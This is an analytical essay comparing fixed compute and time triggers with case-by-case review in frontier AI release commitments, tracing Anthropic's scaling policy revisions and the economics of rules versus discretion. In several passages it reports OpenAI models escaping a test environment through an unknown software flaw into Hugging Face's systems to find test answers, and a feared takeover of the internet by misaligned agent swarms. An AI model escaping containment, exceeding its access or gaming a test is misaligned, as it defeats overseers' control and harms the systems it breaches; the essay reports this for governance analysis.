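# Fixed compute and time triggers or case-by-case judgement in frontier AI release commitments

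## What a release commitment is and where its trigger sits

A release commitment is a developer's promise about what must happen before it trains a new frontier model further, uses it internally or offers it to the public. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and few companies build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A developer may adopt a commitment voluntarily, rival developers may agree to exchange commitments, or a legislature may impose the same terms on all of them. In each case, the drafter has to specify what triggers the commitment. The trigger can be a number or a date fixed in advance, or a decision by people who have examined the particular model.

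### The parts of a commitment

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky described the general form of a commitment as a conditional. If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them. His example is a model able to walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction. Three months later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky called the condition a "tripwire" and left enforcement and accountability aside as separate problems. A real commitment has to cover these as well, so besides the trigger and the required action, its text must specify who decides whether the trigger has been met and what happens if the company breaks its word.

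An invented developer, Halden, might write this:

> If training a new model took more than four times as many arithmetic operations as training the last model Halden fully assessed, Halden will not use the new model inside the company until it has completed a full risk assessment. The head of computing certifies both operation counts. If Halden breaks this rule, it will withdraw the model and publish an account of the breach within seven days.

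Or it might write this:

> If the safety board examines a new model and judges it substantially more dangerous than the last model Halden fully assessed, Halden will not use the new model inside the company until it has completed a full risk assessment. The board's three members decide by majority and record their reasons. If Halden breaks this rule, it will withdraw the model and publish an account of the breach within seven days.

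Both wordings require the same action and carry the same consequence. The first has a hard trigger, a condition stated as a number or date, which sets off the action whatever anyone thinks of the particular model. The second relies on discretionary review, in which named people consider the evidence about a particular model and decide whether and how it may go ahead. The head of computing can apply the first by reading two figures off a log, while the board has to weigh evidence to apply the second and may get it wrong.

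Suppose Halden finds a better training method and uses only three times the operations to train a model that can break into corporate networks. The first wording lets its engineers start using the model the same afternoon, while the second lets the board stop them. Now suppose Halden uses five times the operations and gets a weak model that nobody fears. The first wording still requires a full assessment. A breach of the first rule is also easier to prove, because an employee only needs to know the two figures. To prove a breach of the second, she would have to show that the board never met or that Halden ignored its verdict, since an honest but mistaken judgement would not be a breach.

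A voluntary promise is also weak because its maker can rewrite it. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its "AI Safety Levels", tiers of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a third-level model without doing so. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had superseded the old text, and that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete accepted this but pointed out that the detailed warning-sign tests in the original promise were still missing. A careful drafter would state in the commitment who may change it and how openly they must do so, since those terms determine whether a change like this is a breach or an ordinary revision.

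Early proposals were much looser than either of Halden's. In February 2023 OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the leading developers might at some point need to agree on how fast the computing power used for new models could grow. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quoted that remark and replied, "That point is now." It asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", with a government moratorium if the labs would not agree. But nobody knows how powerful a model will be before training it, and in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) the institute instead referred to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test. The letter also didn't explain how verification would work, as Fortune (2023)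 noted at the time. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter's drafters had missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed.

### Training, internal deployment and public release

A commitment can apply at three points: when training starts, when the developer begins internal deployment (use of the model within the company, including before any release), and when the public gets access. Anthropic held back at all three in the autumn of 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, it delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones.

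A promise about one of these moments may not cover the others. The 2023 letter covered only training, not the withdrawal of systems already on the market. Elon Musk took nearly the opposite position in September 2026. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his remark that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A commitment of that kind would let a company use its best model internally for as long as it liked.

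Even "the start of training" needs a definition. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's delay applied to pre-training and that smaller-scale research continued. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 applied to reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy. A promise to "delay training" could refer to either stage, so a company could keep it in one sense while breaking it in the other.

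A commitment that governs only public release can keep outsiders from misusing a model before it is released, but it has been harder to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, relayed in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one of the models was a pre-release system more capable than anything the company then sold. No condition on public release would have applied to that system yet. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. In an August post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI conceded that more capable models are riskier to build and test inside the company.

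Internal use also matters because models now help to build their successors. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Nobody claims that this process already runs without people. In June 2026 Anthropic stated that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These are the companies' own measurements, and more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum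 speed*. In November METR, an outside evaluation nonprofit, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

A developer that finishes model A and promises to wait three months before releasing it can still use A to work on model B from the first day. By the time customers see A, the company may be well into B, and outsiders who judge its progress by what it sells are looking at an old model. Delaying A's release does not slow this work, but a hold on internal use or on the next training run does. That is why Anthropic's 14-day wait, announced in November 2026, restricts the use of a new model to build successors and not its sale. In the same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before training and internal deployment as well as before release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next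 AI model to January* that regulators could block any of the three.

### Compute, baselines and clocks

Most hard triggers count either computation or time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Someone has to decide which operations to count. For example, the proposal Keep the Future Human says that the count for a distilled model, which learns from the output of a larger model, should include the larger model's training. It excludes trial models discarded along the way.

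Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data, so that equal values should mean roughly equal capability. If a new method gets the same result from half the operations, a model trained with it has twice as much effective compute as raw compute. Halden's network-breaking model fell below a raw compute threshold for this reason. The adjustment requires someone to estimate how much better the new method is, which reintroduces a little judgement.

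A trigger based on a compute multiple or elapsed time also needs a baseline model, the earlier model from which the developer counts. Halden chose the last model it had fully assessed. If it had written "the previous model" instead, it could have tripled its compute with each new model without ever triggering a fourfold rule.

These documents set two kinds of time requirement. A waiting period is the minimum time that must pass before the developer may put a model to a given use. A review interval is the maximum time allowed between two full risk assessments, so the company must reassess even if it has trained nothing new.

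### Why developers do not trust one another

A developer that keeps such a promise bears the disadvantage itself, and its rivals may not follow. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. All the labs might be safer if they all slowed down, but one that slows alone risks falling behind.

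Developers describe their situation in much the same way. In July 2026 employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people had signed by September, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, so that pacing would be possible, but they did not ask for a pause. The signatories' agreement did not extend beyond that. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking, but he called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful.

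In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued at greater length that developers must slow the rate at which they improve capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. The Hugging Face break-in had also shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents would do, and he feared that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He had thought the 2023 pause idea made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend). He argued that current models would be worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would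 keep training models but take the time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic took only the first on its own. That step was to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. The second step includes limits on the rate of progress, and Amodei wanted the other companies in democratic countries to join it and governments to help. The third extends coordination to authoritarian states.

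Both documents come from interested parties. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace its chief executive proposed to set, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's earlier call, in June, was genuine. The companies' actions since then show the pressure more exactly than either side's rhetoric. OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down alone, but only for weeks at a time. Amodei called his own six-week delay substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that restraint can benefit a company, since recruits have chosen Anthropic for its responsible practices and rivals have then taken an interest in those practices. The evidence supports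 the claim that no lab has yet been willing to slow down alone for long, but not the stronger claim that no lab can slow down alone.

A writer on the AI Impacts blog asked why Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind don't agree to a mutual pause if they all believe the danger is huge. Part of the reason is antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the legal risk varies with how firmly the labs bind themselves to one another. A lab that pauses on its own runs little risk, because the offence requires an agreement. That makes a unilateral pause the safest form of commitment in law, but it also leaves a company most exposed to its competitors.

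Developers also cannot observe when a rival's training run began, how much compute it took or how the rival is using an unreleased model internally. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some internal measurements of model quality in November 2026, he acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). But the figures came from tests on OpenAI's private code, so competitors still had to take them on trust. They would have to take a promise to hold a model back on trust too. With a hard trigger, a suspicious rival at least knows which figure to ask for, whereas a safety board's verdict means little to someone who has seen neither the model nor the evidence.

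## Numerical triggers in developers' own policies, 2023 to 2026

Three leading developers have written compute multiples into their own safety policies: Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework (December 2023), and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024). In each policy, the multiple determined when the company would test a model for dangerous capabilities. Reaching it did not delay a release or stop a training run. Any delay depended on the test results and how the company interpreted them.

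Anthropic loosened its trigger in October 2024 and removed it in February 2026. The table's 2024 quotations come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version with the numerical trigger, and its 2026 quotations come from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Policy | Date | What set off a full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version | September 2023 | A 4x increase in effective compute, or three months |
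| OpenAI, first version | December 2023 | A 2x increase in effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, first version | May 2024 | A 6x increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, second version | October 2024 | "4x or more in Effective Compute", or "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" |
| Anthropic, third version | February 2026 | No multiple. A risk report "every 3-6 months", and a further analysis when Anthropic determines that a newly released model is "significantly more capable" |

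The gap between 2x and 6x is large in practice. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, effective compute doubles in just under four months, quadruples in about seven and a half, and grows sixfold in almost ten. Anthropic's time trigger, whether set at three months or six, would therefore be reached before its fourfold compute trigger. If progress then doubled in speed, which in the same example means 81-fold growth in a year, effective compute would quadruple in under four months, and the compute trigger would be reached before a six-month time trigger without any change to the policy.

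OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since rewritten their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 version covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching one of its capability thresholds, and Google DeepMind promised in February 2025 to evaluate its most powerful models regularly. This leaves OpenAI to judge what is plausible and Google DeepMind to decide how often to evaluate. Anthropic's trigger is the easiest to follow from adoption to removal, because the company logged each revision and published a list of its lapses.

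### How Anthropic's trigger worked

Under the second version of Anthropic's policy, staff began with a preliminary assessment, comparing a model with the last one to have gone through a comprehensive assessment. The model needed a new comprehensive assessment if its results on automated tests in dangerous domains had improved at least as much as they would have with a fourfold increase in the earlier model's training compute. It also needed one if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. A model under both limits needed no further testing.

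The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment even when a model was under both limits, but the policy gave the officer no power to skip one that was due. Under a footnote, the officer could also be stricter with a model that came out barely below a danger threshold, limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

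The comprehensive assessment took much more work than checking a numerical trigger. Staff had to map how the model might contribute to a catastrophe and test it without the safety training that could hide its abilities. They also had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to get it to do dangerous work, and informally forecast how much it might improve before the next assessment. The chief executive and the officer then decided whether Anthropic had shown that the model was safely below the thresholds. If not, the company had to treat the model as having crossed them and apply stronger safeguards.

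Anthropic's policy included a numerical trigger for pausing a training run. If a model required the stricter ASL-3 security standard and Anthropic had not yet met it, the company would not train any other model of comparable or greater capability, which it defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute". Staff would monitor new models during pre-training and pause the run if one reached that level. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025, at a cost it later called reasonable, so the clause had little opportunity to apply.

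### The lapses of October 2024

The first version of Anthropic's policy required an assessment every three months. Anthropic published a review of that first year in October 2024, which identified four lapses and is still available on its page of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage might have required an update. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, staff had not designed the evaluations to establish a "6x scaling buffer" mentioned in the policy.

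Anthropic's sixfold buffer was a margin between its existing models and the capabilities it feared, unlike Google DeepMind's 6x, which set the interval between tests. The buffer mattered because, under the 4x trigger, a model that passed with a sixfold margin could be scaled up fourfold before its next test and still fall short of the danger threshold. But Anthropic's methods could not predict such a margin with any confidence. In the second version of its policy, the company replaced the sixfold figure with informal forecasts and kept the 4x trigger. After that, no fixed margin guarded against a model passing one assessment and then crossing a threshold before the next was due.

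Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. An employee who had worked on the policy said more bluntly of the third that the evaluations had missed a significant part of what the models could do, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better testing would not have put them over. That is reassuring about those models, but the same shortfall in testing would matter a great deal for a model near a threshold.

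Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility in its policies and better tracking of compliance with them. In three of the four cases it changed or clarified the requirement. It lengthened the interval to six months, settled the ambiguity about the autonomy tasks and dropped the buffer. For the missing techniques, it began to track the gaps.

Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because a three-month cycle made teams put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones and left them little time to improve their methods. This is believable, and it is the best evidence in the record that one of these numerical triggers had a real drawback. It does not explain why Anthropic doubled the interval, though. A week's grace would have covered the three-day overrun, and the changelog gives no reason for choosing six months over four. The overrun also shows that a fixed trigger makes lateness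 measurable. Anthropic could tell it was three days late only because it had committed to a deadline, and a promise to test "regularly" does not set one.

The same revision also dropped an instruction that staff spend 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities. The first version had treated a 50% success rate on certain tasks as an early sign that a model could replicate itself. The second version made that threshold a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing instead of automatically raising the safety standard. Anthropic argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or set off a false alarm, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Critics at the time replied that a company free to decide later whether a model has reached a threshold can change the criteria as capabilities advance.

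### What "routinely" committed Anthropic to

The second version also left unclear whether Anthropic had to assess its models at least every six months. The company promised to test them "routinely", with preliminary assessments "as needed". The six-month limit applied only when the company carried out a preliminary assessment, and the policy set no schedule for those assessments.

One critic who compared the companies' commitments wanted a plain promise of a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update replied that the policy already contained one and didn't understand the objection. Another reader thought the employee had overstated this. He said the update set a deadline for starting an assessment, whereas the old three-month rule had seemed to set one for finishing it, which is awkward for a team that doesn't know how long the work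 will take.

Suppose Halden, the invented developer, had adopted Anthropic's text and completed its last full assessment on 1 January. If the policy requires a completed assessment every six months, the next is due by 1 July. If six months is when the work must begin, Halden can start on 1 July and finish in early August, because the policy's target of about a month for testing is qualified by "ideally". If the six-month limit applies only at routine checks, Halden can wait until its next one, which might be in September.

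The critic accepted that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months, but complained that he could not cite a clear commitment when comparing companies. This is a serious fault in a hard trigger, whose main advantage is that outsiders can agree on what it requires. A drafter can easily fix it by replacing "routinely" with "at least every 30 days" and stating whether the interval ends when the assessment begins or when it is complete.

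### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version dropped the 4x multiple and the six-month trigger for assessments. It also dropped the description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which many readers had taken as a pledge to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It moved most of the stronger measures planned for later models into a list of recommendations for the industry, which it promised to pursue but did not commit to following alone.

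In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that the prospect of having to meet the old policy's ASL-3 standard had pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. But it found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

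The company had reported the same difficulty with AI research two weeks earlier, on 10 February. It announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic also argued that the US federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required at higher levels. The announcement cited a RAND report according to which security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In the new policy, Anthropic added that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledged that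 this had not yet happened.

Holden Karnofsky, whose if-then formula had shaped such policies from the start, led the rewrite and defended it at greater length. He argued that a public target motivates a company if it is ambitious but achievable. He gave the example of protection against misuse at the ASL-3 level, which people across Anthropic had worked to reach. The next level, he said, was so far out of reach that it led to little useful work. He also denied that a voluntary pause by one company had ever been a main purpose of these policies. In the political climate of early 2026, he thought, a company that paused alone would look alarmist, and rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

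Karnofsky also argued that the old policy put pressure on the people who assessed the models. If they found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop, at great cost to the company. He felt a strong pull to find that models were below the line, although he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Anthropic removed the consequence, but the argument also supports other remedies. A drafter could have someone outside the company make the finding, or could tie the consequence to something that staff cannot easily skew, such as a count of operations.

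Little of this debate concerned the trigger itself. Anthropic's announcement discusses capability thresholds, safeguards and politics, but does not mention the 4x multiple or the six-month interval. Even if every argument in it is sound, the company could have kept both, since they only required it to test its models.

### The time limits that remain

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective from 8 July 2026, still contains several time limits. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report, which gives a general account of the dangers its models pose and its reasons for going ahead. The report must describe the models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.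 It also commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it has followed the policy's procedures.

The schedule for risk reports is a better hard trigger than the one it replaced in that outsiders can see whether a report has come out, whereas they could not see whether Anthropic had carried out a preliminary assessment. The company published the first report in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August. One drawback is that new models can go into use between reports. The 30-day rule for internal models also has a weakness, because the 30 days start when Anthropic makes a determination and the policy sets no deadline for making it.

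Anthropic's definition of dangerous progress in automated AI research also still includes a number. In February the threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April Anthropic explained that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not twice the productivity of its researchers. In July it revised the definition again, so that it will not treat the acceleration test as met if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

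Such revisions can determine whether a real case meets the trigger. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which resembles the doubling in the policy. Under the July wording, that would not be enough by itself, because the overall pace must also double against both what Anthropic would have expected and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), relaying a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic announced in the same month that it had activated part of the policy. The account is second-hand and gives little detail, but if it is right, the conditional parts of the third version have had some effect.

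Anthropic now also sets dated goals for its safety work in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, though missing one doesn't delay a model. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of breaking its own weapons filters by 1 January 2027 that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try. On 19 October, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounty programmes that ran from April to September. This fits Karnofsky's view that achievable targets get work done, but Anthropic both chose the target and judged whether it had succeeded.

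### The argument over the retreat

Williams and Freund gave the most careful outside assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which they published with GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but wrote in their own names. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. A company that breaks such a pledge can expect public scrutiny and perhaps a regulator's attention, but it will not provoke the same response by releasing a model after publishing a report that admits the risk is high. They therefore thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

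Williams and Freund came to see Anthropic's decision more favourably by comparing its options. The company could have kept the pledge and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and used its escape clause, a footnote that let it relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought this would tempt the company to argue that its own models added little to the danger, even when they added a lot. They preferred that Anthropic drop the pledge and explain why, as it did. They had doubted that it would ever pause, and thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise nobody would carry out.

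That conclusion is reasonable if the choice is between an empty promise and none. But Williams and Freund themselves suggested commitments in between, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to Anthropic's safety goals or requiring the board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. They worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding the new reports. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances.

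The escape clause makes it harder to argue that Anthropic broke a promise. In the first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second, it covered any competitor on track to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pledge to pause was therefore always conditional, and by October 2024 the condition was fairly easy to meet. Still, Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them. They also acknowledge that others consider the original pledge stronger than Anthropic's defenders now suggest.

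Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, was harsher. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces his list of complaints about Anthropic, including that it abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin listed this alongside the company's large purchases of computing power and heavy spending on automated AI research. He also objected that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with new laws had no binding provisions on internal deployment.

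Amodei replied with his own list, including Anthropic's support for a California safety law, its strict filtering of biological requests and its decision to delay the model Mythos. Thezvi accepts that these choices cost the company a good deal, and they are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety. But Calvin's complaint was about what the company is obliged to do, so a list of voluntary choices doesn't answer it.

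### Wrong, costly or only rewritable

The 6x buffer was flawed because Anthropic had no reliable way to measure the margin it had committed to. There is no comparable objection to the 4x multiple, which remained in the policy from September 2023 to February 2026. Anthropic never claimed in its changelog that the multiple had caused needless tests or failed to catch a dangerous model. The company did warn that effective compute was a new concept and that it might replace the metric, but it then removed the trigger without adopting another metric.

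The burden of keeping the commitments explains more, but only some of it. Anthropic said the three-month interval harmed the quality of its evaluations. The 2026 rewrite was a response to a much greater burden that Anthropic had only forecast, a long pause while rivals moved ahead. Anthropic expected to reach the higher thresholds soon and did not believe it could meet the requirements attached to them. It may well have been right, but it changed the policy before the forecast could be tested.

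Between October 2024 and May 2025, Anthropic reduced what its policy required three times, each time shortly before or after the old wording caused a difficulty. In October 2024 it doubled a testing interval that it had just missed. On 31 March 2025, about two months before it activated ASL-3, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. When Obsolete reported that Anthropic had not kept this promise, the company pointed to the October 2024 revision, but its changelog lists the decision under March 2025. On 14 May 2025, in the month when the ASL-3 security standard first applied, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. In May, for example, it argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and much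 less from an employee stealing one.

Karnofsky pushed for the third version of Anthropic's policy for about a year before it took effect, but the formal requirements for changing it are light. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. If changes applied only after 90 days, and never to a model already in training, the company could still correct a bad number but could not change the policy to escape a deadline it was about to miss.

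Nine months after removing its numerical trigger, Anthropic adopted a fixed 14-day wait before it uses a new model to build successors. The company evidently does not regard fixed numbers as unworkable in general, though it can change this one too.

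## Deciding when a fixed rule is better than judgement

Lawyers and economists have long compared fixed rules with case-by-case judgement in writing about flood defences, inflation and cartels. Much of their reasoning also applies to a developer that promises to hold a model back. With some arithmetic, it can be used to estimate roughly how far a developer must lean towards haste before a fixed date does better than its judgement, and how easily rivals must be able to detect a breach before a promise between them can hold.

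### What it costs to write and apply a rule

Legal scholars call a requirement a rule if the lawmaker decides its content before anyone acts, and a standard if a judge or official decides it afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A hard trigger is a rule, while a discretionary review applies a standard.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules and standards by who has to work out what the law requires, and how often. Whoever writes a rule does this work once, in advance, for every case the rule will cover, so a good rule takes a lot of effort to write. A standard takes less effort to write, but everybody who wants to obey or enforce it has to work out what it requires in each new case. Rules are therefore better when cases are frequent and alike, because careful drafting replaces many separate inquiries.

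A fixed compute trigger can save time overall even though frontier releases are rare, because the company is not the only one that applies it. Suppose a sound trigger takes 2,000 more hours to write than a sentence telling a safety board to use its judgement, and saves 100 hours each time someone applies it. It recovers the extra hours after 20 applications. A single company might need years to reach that number, and the trigger could be out of date by then. But if a rival, a regulator, an evaluator and a journalist also check whether each model has met the trigger, each model adds five applications, and it takes only four models to reach 20.

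How similar two releases are depends on what is being decided. New models may differ in training method, skills and the ways they fail, so an earlier verdict rarely settles whether the next one is safe. But the check for whether six months have passed since the last full assessment is the same for every release.

Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is. This distinction helps answer the common complaint that compute thresholds are crude. In legal terms, Halden's fourfold trigger was underinclusive when it missed the network-breaking model and overinclusive when it caught the weak one. Halden could add a lower multiple for new training methods and an exemption for models that fail a basic skills test. The result would still be a rule, though a longer one that takes more work. A standard can be just as crude, such as one requiring the board to block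 anything "more dangerous than before". The crudeness of simple rules does not mean that Halden should wait until it has a model before deciding what to require.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make the main argument in this field for starting with judgement in *From Principles to Rules*. They advise regulators to begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and to move towards specific rules over time. They write that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Anthropic made a similar complaint about its three-month testing interval.

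Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice, and accept that anyone who disputes them might prefer more rules. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with not knowing exactly what the regulator wants.

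Anthropic's later trouble with its capability thresholds supports the first two assumptions. But the advice depends on an overseer. Schuett and colleagues want regulators and third parties to closely monitor how developers apply the principles, and to urgently build the capacity to do so. A voluntary commitment may have no such overseer, and rivals who exchange promises cannot inspect one another as a regulator could. Without an overseer, the gap between the developer's incentives and the public interest becomes a reason for more rules.

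Schuett and colleagues' example of a specific rule prescribes a set protocol for testing a model. A trigger prescribes when to test, which takes much less knowledge. A rule can require a full assessment every six months even if nobody knows which biology test works best. Schuett and colleagues allow for this when they say that some requirements could already be rules and that the right level of detail may differ between requirements. Their case for judgement is persuasive for deciding whether a model is safe, but much less so for deciding when someone must assess it.

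### Why a sincere plan fails when its author can reconsider

Even a developer with good judgement and honest intentions may do better with a fixed rule. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, proved the equivalent for governments. Even when everyone agrees on the goal and the policymaker knows exactly what its actions will do, picking the best action at each moment can produce a worse overall result than following a fixed rule. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising this was, because the problem arises even in a society of identical households with no greedy ruler or conflict of interest.

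Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, and a government could achieve this by refusing to build dams and levees. But once the houses are standing, protecting them is the best choice. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees. The government makes a sensible decision each time and still ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, unless a law forbids the houses.

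Kydland and Prescott set this out over two periods. Call the policies π₁ and π₂, people's decisions x₁ and x₂, and the welfare of society S. People choose x₁ partly by guessing what π₂ will be. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so a policymaker with discretion ignores the effect of π₂ on x₁. The best plan would count it. The calculation therefore leaves out this term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

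Deciding moment by moment gives the best result only if people's early decisions don't respond to the later policy, or if those decisions have no overall effect on society, counting both their direct effects and their effects through what people do next.

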